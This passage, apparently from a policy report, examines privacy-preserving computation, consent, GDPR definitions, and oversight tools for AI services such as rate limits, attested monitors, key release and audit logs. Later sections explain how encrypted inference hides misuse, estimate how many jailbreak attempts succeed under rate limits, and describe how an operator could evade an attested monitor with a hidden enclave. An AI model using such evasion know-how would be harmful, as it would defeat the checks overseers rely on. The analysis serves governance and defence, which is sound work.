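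The law may also fail to protect people it covers, because a regulator still has to discover that two companies combined their data. Encryption makes this harder by leaving fewer readable records to find.

### The attempt to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. Under its change to the GDPR's definition of personal data, data would not necessarily have been personal for one organisation just because another could identify the person. The package would also have let the Commission specify when pseudonymised data fall outside the GDPR.

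Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supported both changes. The first would have put the court's approach into legislation, and the second would have kept the authorities that enforce the law from being the only ones to define its scope. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, opposed a definition centred on the individual company in its *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026), pointing out that people in pseudonymised data often remain identifiable once several organisations combine or enrich their records.

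The disagreement matters for PSI because two companies can together link records about the same person, even though each can truthfully say that it cannot identify the people on the other's list. A test that considered each company separately could miss this, although the court's current approach already considers the help a company is likely to get from others.

Member state governments rejected the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their common position on 21 October. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. A Council paper proposes a new Article 29a, which would list factors for deciding whether a person is identifiable and ask the EDPB for an opinion on when pseudonymisation is effective. This is close to what Truth on the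 Market warned against, since the EDPB is made up of the enforcers.

When White reported on 22 October, the European Parliament had not yet agreed on its position, so negotiations on a final text could not begin. The existing definition applies in the meantime. The EDPB's guidelines could also still change, because they are a draft that was open for comment until 30 October (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026).

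### Asking for data that nobody can read

The GDPR gives people the right to ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them. Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, reports that Uber drivers used such requests to defend their rights at work. A study by the European Trade Union Institute found that the Commission's proposal would weaken such rights for employees.

Yew and colleagues quote Veale's concern that rights tied to personal data usually end when the data stop being personal. Encryption can weaken the right of access even while the data are still personal. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, an organisation that can show it cannot identify a person does not have to grant access unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible. A company that stores a million ciphertexts, for example, may be unable to tell which ones belong to the person asking.

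How much this matters depends on who holds the key. A loan applicant can still ask the bank, which holds the key, so the scoring company's inability to help is only an inconvenience. A customer is worse off when a shop and an advertising firm compare long lists using private set intersection (PSI). She can ask the shop for her purchases and the advertising firm for her viewing history, but neither can tell her whether she was among the matches. She may not need to know if the only output was a total for 10,000 people, but if the companies passed the matches to a model that set her insurance premium, she would need to know to challenge the premium.

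Encryption doesn't make this problem inevitable. Companies could keep a record of every joint computation, including its purpose and the other party, and give it to customers on request. The record would not show a customer whether her data matched, but Mastercard's cardholders could have learned from it that Google was the other party.

### Wage gaps and other uses that people agreed to

People have also used the same tools to investigate the powerful. Yew and colleagues describe a Boston project, begun in 2013 and repeated several times, in which employers used MPC to measure pay differences by race and gender. Each employer contributed encrypted wage data, and the computation produced only combined figures. A later study used MPC to examine workplace culture and staff diversity with data from people at 54 museums. Lucy Qin, who co-wrote *You Still See Me*, had worked on the Boston project,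 so the paper's criticism does not come from general hostility to the technology.

In both studies, the organisers said in advance which data they would use and exactly what they would compute, and the contributors supplied the data for that purpose. Google's cardholders had no such information. The Boston project may not have asked every employee either, since employers contributed the data. But a pay gap between groups doesn't single out any employee for different treatment, which is the main difference from an insurer's list of smokers.

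The examples so far differ in whether they involve an AI model.

| Case | What came out | Role of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Mastercard | Shop sales linked to advertisements | None reported, joined data only |
| Boston wages | Pay differences between groups | None, combined data only |
| Museum study | Measures of diversity and workplace culture | None, combined data only |
| Synopsis | Number of similar messages | A model encodes the messages, and MPC compares them |
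| Fraud detection with PSI and MPC (proposed) | A model for spotting fraud | Training on data from several companies |

None of these cases shows a company running a trained model on encrypted data to judge a particular person. Synopsis comes closest to private inference, but its designers built it to stop journalists from examining individuals. The risk is still plausible, because a company that has joined two data sets can use the result as input to a model. But almost all the evidence that encryption has led to more profiling comes from advertising.

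Defenders of these tools can also reply that without encryption, companies would often share the data openly. Xiao and colleagues, for example, cite another project that collects donated WhatsApp messages, which keeps their full text and removes only email addresses and phone numbers. They also cite researchers who published two billion messages from the chat service Discord in plaintext, including many from minors. Keeping messages under MPC is clearly better for the people who wrote them than either of these practices.

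The argument that encryption replaces a worse form of sharing is weaker in Google's case. Google had previously let advertisers upload customers' email addresses and had bought information from data brokers such as Experian and Acxiom, so open or lightly protected sharing was already happening. But shops had trouble connecting the addresses to their advertisements, and the brokers' sales data were imprecise or arrived too late. Mastercard's data filled that gap. If Mastercard would have refused to hand over readable records, as its public statements suggest, then encryption made possible a link between searches and purchases that would not otherwise have existed.

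## Studies of consent to encrypted computation

Nobody asked Mastercard's cardholders whether Google could use their purchases to measure its advertising. Kacsmar, Duddu and colleagues described a similar arrangement to 22 people in the United States and asked how acceptable they found it (*Comprehension from Chaos*, 2023). Kacsmar's 2023 slide presentation cites the same interviews under an earlier subtitle, *What Users Understand and Expect from Private Computation*.

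### What 22 people thought of private computation

In video interviews of about an hour, the researchers described four uses of personal data in random order. For each use, participants considered a version without special protection, then one with private computation, and rated each version from completely unacceptable to completely acceptable.

| Use | Without private computation | With private computation | Effect on ratings |
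|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring advertisements | An advertising company and a card company share their data | The advertising company can identify only its own users' purchases | Better |
| Finding contacts on a social media app | A new user uploads all their contacts | The app learns only which contacts already use it | Better |
| Measuring wage gaps | An organisation collects readable salaries | Secure multi-party computation (MPC) hides who earns what | Much better, and nobody called it unacceptable |
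| Publishing census results | Researchers can ask for totals and averages | Researchers can ask anything, but the system blocks questions that reveal too much | Worse |

The purpose mattered more to participants than the technique. They generally approved of the census and the wage study because they saw a benefit to society, while some thought measuring advertisements exploited people. Participants also wanted companies to ask first, and one would have moved from "completely unacceptable" to "completely acceptable" if the company had prompted users.

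The census result shows that people can also object to secrecy itself. Participants wanted to know who would decide which questions to block, and some suspected that officials would use the restrictions to withhold information. Auditors who cannot see a provider's records have a similar complaint.

The descriptions given to participants may have made private computation look better than it is. In every case except the census, participants were told that under the private version the organisation could not use the data for any other purpose, and they gave this as a reason for preferring it. Encryption alone does not guarantee this, because whoever receives a list of matches can use it for other purposes. Hearing the unprotected version first may also have made the private one seem better by comparison.

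In the advertising example, the company still learned what its own users had bought. The protection covered only cardholders who did not use the company's service, so it did little for the people whose records the two companies wanted to link.

### What they understood

All 22 participants had heard of encryption, but none could confidently say where they had come across MPC. Many could not define private computation at the start. After discussing the examples, all of them described it reasonably accurately, though they had neither received nor asked for an explanation of the mathematics.

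Some participants still trusted the wrong things. One believed that personal data could not be recovered once combined into a total, but the advertising firm in the earlier example could recover one customer's $40 by subtracting one total from another. Another assumed that any practice described in a company's terms and conditions must be legal.

At the end, each participant edited an explanation written by the previous ones. The final version includes the purpose, an illustrated example, where the result will appear and, "if true", a promise that the company will use the information for nothing else. It also includes a promise that nobody can trace the data back to the person, but this is often false for small groups. One participant had noticed this problem in the illustration, which showed the ages of only two men and two women.

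These interviews are good evidence of the reasons people give, but a sample of 22 is too small to show how common each view is. Most were under 45 and had a degree, and none was making a real decision. In *Perceptions and Practicalities for Private Machine Learning*, Kacsmar adds that acceptance depends on how many organisations take part and whether the sharing goes both ways.

### Larger surveys

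McCall, Carreira and colleagues (2026), in *You do understand that people don't trust technology?*, tested explanations of trusted execution environments (TEEs) on 966 people in the United States. Participants imagined joining a medical study or buying a smart home device, then answered true-or-false questions about the protection. In the first of two surveys, they correctly answered 86.5 percent of questions about what a TEE can do, but only 71.5 percent of those about its limits. Guessing would give 50 percent, so if participants guessed whenever they did not know an answer, they knew about 73 percent of the answers on capabilities and 43 percent of those on limits.

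People understood better when the explanation used plain language and gave a specific example of an attack that the TEE prevents, but their willingness to take part hardly changed. Whichever explanation they read, about a fifth were definitely willing and about half were maybe willing. This does not contradict the interviews, because the first survey compared explanations of an imagined service that always used a TEE, whereas Kacsmar and colleagues compared protected and unprotected sharing.

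He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*, asked 833 job seekers in Europe about donating data to check hiring software for bias. MPC would let an auditor compare hiring rates between ethnic groups without seeing any individual applicant's ethnicity. Participants put the type of data and the privacy protection near the top when they ranked the features of such a scheme directly, but the fairness goal and the payment (at most a $5 gift card) counted for more when they chose between complete schemes.

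Participants were also more willing to share when the scheme asked for more data and used it for more purposes. He et al. suspect this was because people thought they were contributing more to fairness. The survey had just explained how hiring software can discriminate, which may have strengthened this effect. Whatever the reason, what people say about privacy in general does not reliably predict which scheme they will accept.

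The study also shows how easily a notice can mislead. In the protocol He and colleagues describe, a trusted third party picks a random number and makes two shares of each sensitive answer, one by adding the number and one by subtracting it. It keeps one share and gives the other to the hiring company. If the answer is 1 and the random number is 40, the shares are 1 + 40 = 41 and 1 − 40 = −39, and half their sum is 1 again. The third party therefore handles the readable answer before splitting it. The survey said that no single party has full access to sensitive data under this kind of protection, which would be accurate only if applicants' own devices made the split.

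*The Role of Privacy Guarantees in Voluntary Donation of Private Data* reports a 2024 survey of 485 people about donating medical data. The researchers varied the privacy guarantees and who checked them. Whether the recipient was a business or a nonprofit strongly influenced how much privacy respondents expected, and those expectations partly explained their willingness to donate.

### What the experts thought users needed to know

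For *Exploring Design and Governance Challenges in the Development of Privacy-Preserving Computation*, Agrawal, Binns and colleagues (2021) interviewed nine specialists in 2020: three cryptography researchers, three people from industry, two policy experts and one designer. Few prioritized users' understanding or acceptance of the technology. The designer could think of few situations where a phone user would need to know which technique was in use, and a data scientist doubted that users' lack of understanding was a problem.

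The experts and Kacsmar's participants agree that users do not need to understand the mathematics, but differ on whether users need to know that the computation is happening. The experts often saw encryption as a way for organisations to protect trade secrets or to carry out analyses that the law might otherwise block. One government adviser described security services finding suspects across several databases without combining the data in readable form. The adviser expected this to be easier to justify under British law because it would intrude less on innocent people. The innocent people in those databases would have no chance to consent to the search.

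Some of the experts worried about accountability and suggested certifying services or letting representatives decide for a community, since nobody can keep making decisions about every use of their data. Agrawal and colleagues warn that specialists could otherwise impose private computation on people without their consent. The nine experts cannot represent the industry, and only one of them designed products, but a dispute four years later centred on this lack of consent.

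### Apple's Enhanced Visual Search

In December 2024, the software developer Jeff Johnson found a setting called Enhanced Visual Search switched on in his iPhone's Photos app. It lets people search their pictures for landmarks such as the Golden Gate Bridge, even if the pictures have no saved location. Apple had described the system in October in *Combining Machine Learning and Homomorphic Encryption in the Apple Ecosystem*:

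1. A model on the phone looks for a part of the photo that may contain a landmark. It converts that part into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what it looks like.
2. The phone encrypts the embedding with homomorphic encryption (HE) and keeps the key.
3. Apple's index of landmarks is divided into sections. The phone picks the section most likely to contain a match and tells the server which one to search.
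4. The phone mixes in fake requests, and a relay run by another company hides its network address.
5. The server compares the encrypted embedding with the landmarks in that section and returns encrypted scores and names.
6. The phone decrypts them, chooses the best match and labels the photo.

This is private inference under HE in a mass-market product. It is practical because the phone runs the models and the server only compares short lists of numbers.

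Apple's defence was that the server learns nothing about the user's photos. *About Enhanced Visual Search in Photos* says that Apple cannot decrypt the requests or link them to an account, does not store them and uses them for nothing else. The defence is mostly convincing, but "nothing" is slightly too strong because the server has to know which section to search, and this choice could hint at what is in the photo. Apple limits this leak with differential privacy. Its ε of 0.8 gives somewhat weaker protection than the 0.5 in the earlier shop example, with a factor of about 2.2 instead of 1.65. The promises not to store requests or use them for other purposes depend on Apple's conduct, not on the encryption.

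Johnson's main objection was that Apple had not asked for permission. *Privacy of Photos.app's Enhanced Visual Search* (2025), a collection of reactions, quotes his argument that privacy means ownership as well as secrecy, so no technique can replace consent. He did not want to search for landmarks, so he gained nothing by accepting even a tiny risk. The phone could also send data before its owner used the search, even if the owner had chosen not to upload photos to Apple's cloud.

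Apple's feature for analysing people's photos for landmarks with AI probably arrived on 28 October 2024, according to a report in The Register that beSpacific's *Apple auto-opts everyone into having their photos analyzed by AI for landmarks* reprints in part. Apple's policy document is dated 18 November. The cryptographer Matthew Green discovered the setting on holiday, after taking about 400 photos of recognisable places, and would have liked to study the design before using it. The writer Nick Heer thought Apple had built the feature responsibly in nearly every way, but found it hard to trust because Apple had explained it poorly and turned it on by default.

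Becker reported in *No opt-in* that switching the feature off apparently did not undo what it had already sent. If Apple deletes requests as promised, there is nothing left to remove, but users have to trust that it does.

One commenter, who found Johnson's writing a little sensationalist, agreed that the feature should have been off by default, but warned that people already complain about too many permission requests and that some would never discover a feature they had to turn on themselves. Apple could have reduced both problems by asking the first time someone searched for a landmark, when the benefit was obvious, even if the results then took a while to appear.

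Other critics feared that a government could order Apple to look for different images. The server could add an encrypted warning to its reply, and the phone could decrypt the warning and act on it, much as the app in the earlier example revealed a user's pregnancy by loading an advertisement for pushchairs. There is no evidence that Apple has done this. Someone who agreed to a search for landmarks would not have agreed to a search for banned symbols, even though the encrypted requests could look the same.

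The dispute does not show how most iPhone users felt, because the critics were largely developers and other people who follow privacy closely. None of them demonstrated a leak.

### Consent from the wrong person

Johnson owned both the phone and the photos. In other cases, the person who can consent is not the person the data is about. Apple also uses HE to identify callers and to check whether a website contains adult content. A parent who turns on the web filter makes a choice about a child's browsing, and a phone that looks up an unknown number sends an encrypted query about the caller.

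Finding contacts can be more dangerous. One of Kacsmar's participants worried that an abusive former partner could find someone through a mutual friend. Even if the friend agrees to upload an address book and the encryption works, the resulting connection could put that person in danger. In the loan example, the bank can agree to the scoring company's terms, but its agreement is not evidence of what the applicant wants.

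Even when the people whose data is used are asked for consent, they may not be free to refuse. He et al. note that job seekers may be unable to give valid consent because employers have so much power over them. A loan applicant who needs the money is in a similar position.

### What a usable notice would say

Kacsmar's participants wanted to know the purpose, the organisations involved, the data they use, how long they keep them and what protection remains missing. The results on TEEs suggest stating the limits outright, because people are bad at working them out. A notice should also name whoever can read the result. For the supermarket and the life insurer, it might contain the following:

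| Item | What the customer would read |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The insurer wants to find customers who declared themselves non-smokers but buy cigarettes |
| Data | Your cigarette purchases over the past year and the insurer's list of non-smokers |
| Who can read the result | The insurer, which receives the names on both lists |
| Possible consequence | Your premium may rise |
| What encryption protects | The insurer does not see other shoppers' names, and the supermarket does not see the insurer's list |
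| What it does not protect | If you are on both lists, the insurer learns that you bought cigarettes |
| Duration | One comparison a year, with matches kept for two years |
| How to refuse | Tell the supermarket by 1 March, at no cost to you. Refusing later stops future comparisons but does not recall names already sent |

The supermarket could instead write that it uses advanced encryption to compare records without sharing them. That would be accurate, but a customer would not understand what she was agreeing to.

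Even with the full notice, she cannot check that the companies keep to the stated purpose. One of Kacsmar's participants believed private computation was feasible but asked who would police it.

An honest notice would also defeat this comparison, since the smokers the insurer is looking for have the most reason to refuse. Fraud investigations have the same problem. Audits that rely on donated data have a related one, because they may mismeasure a gap in hiring if one ethnic group refuses more often than another. In these cases, someone other than the data subject has to decide whether the computation is justified.

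## Proposals for access rules, permitted computations and audit logs

Consent does not restrain a client who wants to misuse a service, and some developers of private inference now acknowledge this. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) sped up language models that run under secure multi-party computation (MPC) between two servers. Their impact statement warns that faster private inference could let people use powerful models without showing the provider anything, which would weaken any monitoring that depends on reading queries. As partial remedies, they suggest checking who may use the service, limiting how often they may use it, and auditing results at the points where the service deliberately reveals them, but they tested none of these.

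Such warnings are brief, if they appear at all. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) notes that encryption preserves whatever harmful content a model produces and may make finished answers harder to audit and filter. Min and colleagues built their encrypted filter because successful attacks might otherwise stay invisible to the server. By contrast, Yu and colleagues write that their faster homomorphic encryption (HE) aims to avoid new risks to data security or user privacy, an aim that does not cover misuse by clients.

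*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of 50 ways to give customers assurance about AI services, points out that every cryptographic method needs the provider to run the protocol. The provider can therefore set conditions before agreeing to compute on anything hidden. It has no such control over someone who downloads an open model and runs it at home.

### Accounts and limits on use

An access check works with any form of encryption because the client logs in before sending a prompt. It keeps out people the provider has banned or never admitted, but it doesn't stop a paying customer who turns to fraud or a thief who has that customer's password.

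Honest users also lose some privacy through the check. A provider that cannot read a question still learns that a named person used a service for cancer patients at three in the morning. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, suggests that a service could accept proof of age from an outside identity checker without learning who the user is. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, compare the usual way of checking age to showing a driving licence in a bar, where the barman needs only the customer's age but also sees their name and address.

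Complete anonymity would make bans useless, since the provider couldn't recognize a banned user who returned. The identity checker could instead give each person one permanent pseudonym per service. The provider could then ban the pseudonym, although someone it banned by mistake would have no easy way to regain access.

Limits on the number of requests also work without reading prompts. If each attempt to get a blocked answer succeeds with probability 0.5 percent, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

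1 − 0.995ⁿ

The probability of success is about 92 percent for 500 attempts and about 10 percent for 20. A limit of 20 attempts a day therefore keeps the probability low on the first day, but a client who continues for 30 days makes 600 attempts and has about a 95 percent chance of success. With 30 accounts, the same client can make those 600 attempts in one day.

The first success takes 200 attempts on average, or ten days at the limit of 20 a day. This delay helps only if something else happens in those ten days, such as a complaint from a victim or an update to the filter. The limit also depends on a check that stops one person from opening 30 accounts, so the two measures should be used together. The limit would restrict honest users too. For example, a translator with 60 documents would reach it in a morning, so the provider would have to grant exceptions to customers it has examined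 more closely.

Slow cryptography already acts as a crude limit on private inference. In Ma and colleagues' tests, one pass through GPT-Neo, the slowest model in their main comparison, took 5.1 seconds, plus 4.4 seconds to prepare the keys. If an answer of 100 tokens needs 100 passes, 500 answers would occupy their two GPUs for about five and a half days, compared with almost seven for the older system SIGMA. That gain is modest, but a few more like it would remove this unplanned limit, and providers would then have to replace it.

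### Audits where the results come out

The third remedy depends on who receives the results. In the loan example, the bank reads the scores and has legal duties and a known location, so a regulator can inspect the bank on site and compare the scores with its decisions.

A chatbot's answer becomes readable only on the client's device. The provider's app could check it there, but a fraudster can alter or replace the app. Output audits therefore suit services whose results go to a bank, hospital or employer, but offer little protection against a private individual who intends harm.

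Bluemke and colleagues raise a harder case, an app that uses a language model for therapy. Its owner should check that the answers follow professional guidelines, but shouldn't read what patients say. They propose tools that would let the owner validate the answers without learning anything about a particular patient. They describe this as a goal and don't test it, but Google has since built a system that could do part of this.

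### Checking a computation before it runs

An overseer can also restrict which computations anyone may perform. The *UN Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023) calls this policy enforcement. The people who supply the data control which computations may run and who may receive each result. One part of the system translates their rules into a form that a computer can apply, and another part enforces them. In the loan example, the rules might allow the bank to receive each score and the regulator to receive the difference between two districts, with no other results released to anyone.

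*Picachv* (2025) applies such rules to database queries. Its monitor intercepts the plan for a query and tracks each piece of data while the query runs. A hospital could require, for example, that ages leave the database only as ten-year ranges, and the monitor would block a query that listed exact ages. *Picachv* uses the proof checker Coq to verify the rules by which the monitor tracks data. The monitor can also run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which lets the hospital confirm that it is active. The proof covers only whether the monitor applies the policy correctly, so a carelessly written policy could still expose sensitive data.

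*Taypsi* (2023), a programming language, does a similar job for MPC. The parties state separately what the program should compute and what must stay private. Taypsi rewrites the program to follow the privacy policy before it runs, so programs run considerably faster than in earlier languages that enforced the policy during the computation.

MPC can also give each party a veto, as with the two hospitals that split a key. Bluemke and colleagues suggest using this to put sensitive decisions under joint control, much as some safe-deposit boxes need several keys. A patients' organisation could hold one of the shares and decline to take part in any computation that singled out a patient. However, any necessary party can also block a useful study or delay it by responding slowly.

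Rules about which computations are permitted are much better at preventing profiling than at preventing fraud. A program can check, for example, that a computation releases only totals for at least 50 customers. But a chatbot is permitted to run its model on any prompt, including one that asks for help with fraud.

### Keys that only approved programs can obtain

A rule is easier to enforce if the data stay unreadable to any program that the rule doesn't name. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe a system of this kind that Google uses to study how people use its AI tools. It relies on TEEs and works as follows:

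1. Google writes an access policy that names the programs that may process the data and sets limits, such as the amount of noise in the results.
2. It records the policy in a public log, along with the software of a key service that runs in a TEE.
3. A user's device checks that both are in the log. It then encrypts its data with a key from the service and ties the data to the policy.
4. The key service gives the decryption key only to TEEs that run the programs named in the policy.
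5. The programs combine data from many devices, add noise and release the total.

The policy can also limit how often a program may use the data. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), which describes an earlier version, gives the example of a policy that lets each program read the data once. The key service keeps the record of past uses together with the keys, so an operator who restarts the service to erase the record also destroys the keys.

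In one of Google's uses, a language model inside the TEE reads each upload and sorts it into categories before another program counts them. A provider could use the same method to estimate misuse. Under HE, the service in the earlier example could not distinguish a day when 10 of 1,000 prompts were harmful from a day when 900 were. If a model inside the TEE counted the harmful prompts and added noise with an average size of 1, the provider could easily tell the two days apart, provided that the model recognised harmful prompts reasonably well. The noise would still prevent the provider from finding out who had sent them.

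The published policy leaves out what the system does with each upload before computing the totals. Cheu and colleagues explain that the policy doesn't have to specify this, since the privacy guarantee holds either way. Outsiders can therefore verify that nobody sees an individual's data, but not which question the language model answers about each person, which could be whether they are planning fraud or whether they are pregnant. This is a serious gap for someone who objects to the purpose of the analysis and not only to exposure.

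A newer version, described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), puts the whole program into the policy, so anyone can read it in the public log. Google uses this version to train models for its Android keyboard. Operators can still load private instructions for processing each person's data while the program runs, but a reader of the program can at least see that it accepts them.

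Daly and colleagues also had to handle crashes. Suppose a program trains a model for 1,000 rounds and releases a noisy copy every ten. If it fails during round 206, its replacement may resume from the end of any round from 200 to 205, but no earlier. If it started earlier, it would release the result of round 200 a second time with fresh noise, which would weaken the protection just as a repeated query would.

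Several weaknesses remain. An operator could surround one real person with fake participants, leaving only the noise to protect that person. The length of encrypted data and the timing of programs can leak information. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) says Google's policies also have to stay simple enough for outside researchers to judge, which is difficult when the privacy guarantee depends on many machines working together. Somebody also has to read the public log, and the volunteers who inspected NEAR AI and Venice did this with only mixed success.

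Key release cannot restrict what a company does with data it already has in readable form. The supermarket in the earlier example knows who buys cigarettes, so it can email the insurer a list regardless of the sealed system's policy.

The same mechanism can protect a model from the people who host it. A provider can encrypt its weights and release the key only to a TEE that attests that it is running the approved software, as Gloria Z recommends. If that software includes a safety filter, the host can't run the model without the filter, and so can't secretly sell unfiltered access. This would not reveal fraud that the filter misses.

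### Logs that nobody can quietly edit

Permitted programs still need a record of what they did. A tamper-evident log links its entries so that later changes to them can be detected. In a toy version, the log starts with a fingerprint of 0. For each new entry, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the entry and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101.

| Original entry | Fingerprint | Altered entry | Fingerprint |
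|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 33 | 6 | 34 |
| 9 | 38 | 9 | 45 |

If the provider has already given an auditor the last fingerprint, 38, it can't change just the 5 to a 6 without being caught. In this toy version, it could hide that change by also changing the 9 to a 2, which gives 38 again. Real logs use functions for which nobody knows how to find such a replacement.

Gloria Z proposes logging every run of a model, recording the time, the computing resources used, and fingerprints of the model, the input and the output. Such a log reveals no prompts, and it can work under HE, where the server would record fingerprints of ciphertexts. If a court later ordered a client to decrypt its requests from a certain week, the log would show whether the client had left any out or replaced any with harmless ones. But a client who had destroyed the key could not decrypt them, and the log would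 prove only that the requests existed.

An audit log shows only the events that were entered in it. If sealed software writes the entries, clients and auditors can check that the software includes the logging step, but the operator may have another machine whose software lacks it. The log can also harm privacy, since a list of times and sizes kept for years can show when a particular person was ill, awake or looking for a job.

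### What the host can still see

A cloud company that rents out TEEs cannot read their memory. According to Gloria Z, it can still observe which parts of the memory a program uses, when and how much network traffic flows, and how much power the machines draw. Training a model and running one produce different patterns of power and traffic. The host also knows who pays, how many chips they rent and for how long.

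Hosts could therefore verify their customers' identity, as banks do, and report unusually large jobs to a regulator, without decrypting anything. This would help to find organisations that secretly train powerful models, but not to catch ordinary fraud, which takes too little computation to be reported. Writing 200 letters of 400 tokens with a model of 8 billion parameters takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations, at the common estimate of two operations per parameter for each token. A modern GPU can do that in a second or two. A treaty proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, sets a strict threshold at 10²⁴ operations, almost a billion times more.

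Encryption would also distort the reports, because homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation add so many operations that a host counting raw operations would greatly overestimate how much work a customer using them was doing.

More detailed measurements would improve oversight, but they can weaken the protection that customers are paying for. Researchers have extracted secrets from TEEs by reading counters that record a processor's activity, and a regulator might want to use the same kind of counter. The timing of requests can also sometimes identify a user. Requiring hosts to collect and store finer measurements would give thieves and curious employees more data to exploit.

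### Sending every prompt through an attested monitor

In an analysis written during a MIRI fellowship, Gloria Z proposes that every model run should go through access checks, safety filters and logging inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). A second sealed system would review flagged prompts so that no person had to read them. An auditor would check the attestations and the code without seeing what anyone had written.

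Gloria Z takes seriously the objection that this creates a surveillance tool, and counts the loss of privacy in the name of AI safety among the worst possible outcomes. She replies that an auditor can check how a system handles data without access to the data. Citizens could use the same attestations to verify that a government was not using AI to spy on them.

That reply is convincing about human readers but less so about the monitor, which still reads every prompt. A government could order the operator to make it look for banned political views, as Apple's critics feared for photos. Attestation would reveal that the operator was running a new version, but outsiders would understand the change only if they could inspect the filter. Publishing the filter helps attackers evade it, as Jin and colleagues pointed out about their own design, but citizens have to trust whoever wrote it if it stays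 secret.

Bluemke and colleagues describe the same difficulty more generally. An institution that oversees a flow of information could also misuse it, so someone has to oversee the institution. Proofs and attestations can reduce how much information the institution needs to see, but they don't determine who may change the rules.

There is also a technical hole. The operator of a machine can start a second sealed compartment next to the monitored one and run a model there without any filter. Each compartment is isolated, so the first cannot detect the second. For a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, hiding 1 percent of the capacity would provide

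0.01 × 10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations per second

At that rate, the operator would reach MIRI's threshold of 10²⁴ in about 116 days. An auditor could look for hidden work by comparing the log with power use and network traffic, repeating randomly chosen jobs, or demanding quick calculations that a chip can complete only if it has the declared model in memory. Gloria Z acknowledges that no settled design for this exists.

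She is nevertheless optimistic, because companies already build attested services to attract customers and regulators could reuse the technology. This is partly true, but a company that wants to reassure customers has little commercial reason to defend its system against a government that owns the building and employs the staff. The monitor might be good enough for consumer fraud but currently isn't for an arms-control treaty.

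### Laws that presuppose records or access

Existing laws do not require providers to install such monitors, but some assume that records exist or that officials can examine a model. The EU's AI Act and an Illinois law are the clearest examples.

| Duty | Applies from | Conflict with HE or MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Event logs for high-risk systems (EU) | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products | Small for loan scoring, larger for face recognition |
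| Official evaluations of general-purpose models (EU) | 2 August 2026 | Small if the provider has readable weights |
| Annual audits of large developers (Illinois) | 1 January 2028 | Small, because the audits concern the developer's procedures |

An amendment to the law in the first row took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, by 16 months, the National Law Review reports. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities that were slow to start work.

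*Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor the systems' operation. It does not require credit-scoring systems to keep a copy of the input. A scoring company that uses homomorphic encryption (HE) can record times, errors and model versions, which probably meets much of the requirement, and the bank can log the rest.

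For remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd, Article 12 specifically requires the log to include the input data that led to a match. An HE server can't detect a match, so the provider would have to supply software that writes this part of the log on the key holder's side.

Providers must keep logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control", as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* quotes the Act. A provider that has encrypted everything could argue that it controls very little. Records would still have to be kept, because organisations that use high-risk systems have their own six-month duty, according to a guide by the software company Flux Point Studios. In the loan example that duty falls on the bank, so someone challenging a decision would depend on the bank's logs being complete.

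The EU's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate serious risks across the EU, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. This power is covered by the AI Act's general starting date, which EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives as 2 August 2026. A provider that refuses access faces fines, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

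The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for a model's weights, the machines that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while they use it. The provider must make sure that no technical constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

A provider that uses homomorphic encryption to hide its clients' prompts can usually comply with an official request for the model's weights, because it still has them in readable form. Complying is harder with sealed hardware, which is designed to stop anyone from inspecting the system's state. The provider could give officials an unsealed copy of the model, but they would then need evidence that customers get the same one. A commitment or an attestation could supply that evidence. If officials asked for the weights, proofs about a hidden model would probably not be enough.

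The regulation gives officials less help with reading customers' prompts. It lets them request every level of access that the provider's employees have, but if no employee can read the prompts, that access will not let officials read them either.

One provision conflicts directly with tamper-evident logs. The Commission may require a provider to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect an evaluation. There is a good reason for this, since providers have watched what auditors look for and adapted to it. But if logging can be switched off for officials, a dishonest operator might switch it off too. It would be safer to run the evaluation on a separate machine, or to hide which requests come from officials, as Godinot and colleagues did with cryptography.

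Illinois has chosen yearly audits by private firms instead. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that large developers must hire an independent auditor from 2028. The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this requirement to companies with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own published safety framework and the law's other requirements.

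The auditor must have access to all materials it reasonably needs. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. These terms concern documents and internal controls, and the Senate's text does not require keeping users' prompts, so private inference would not by itself break the law. An auditor could still ask how the developer knows its safeguards work on prompts it cannot read.

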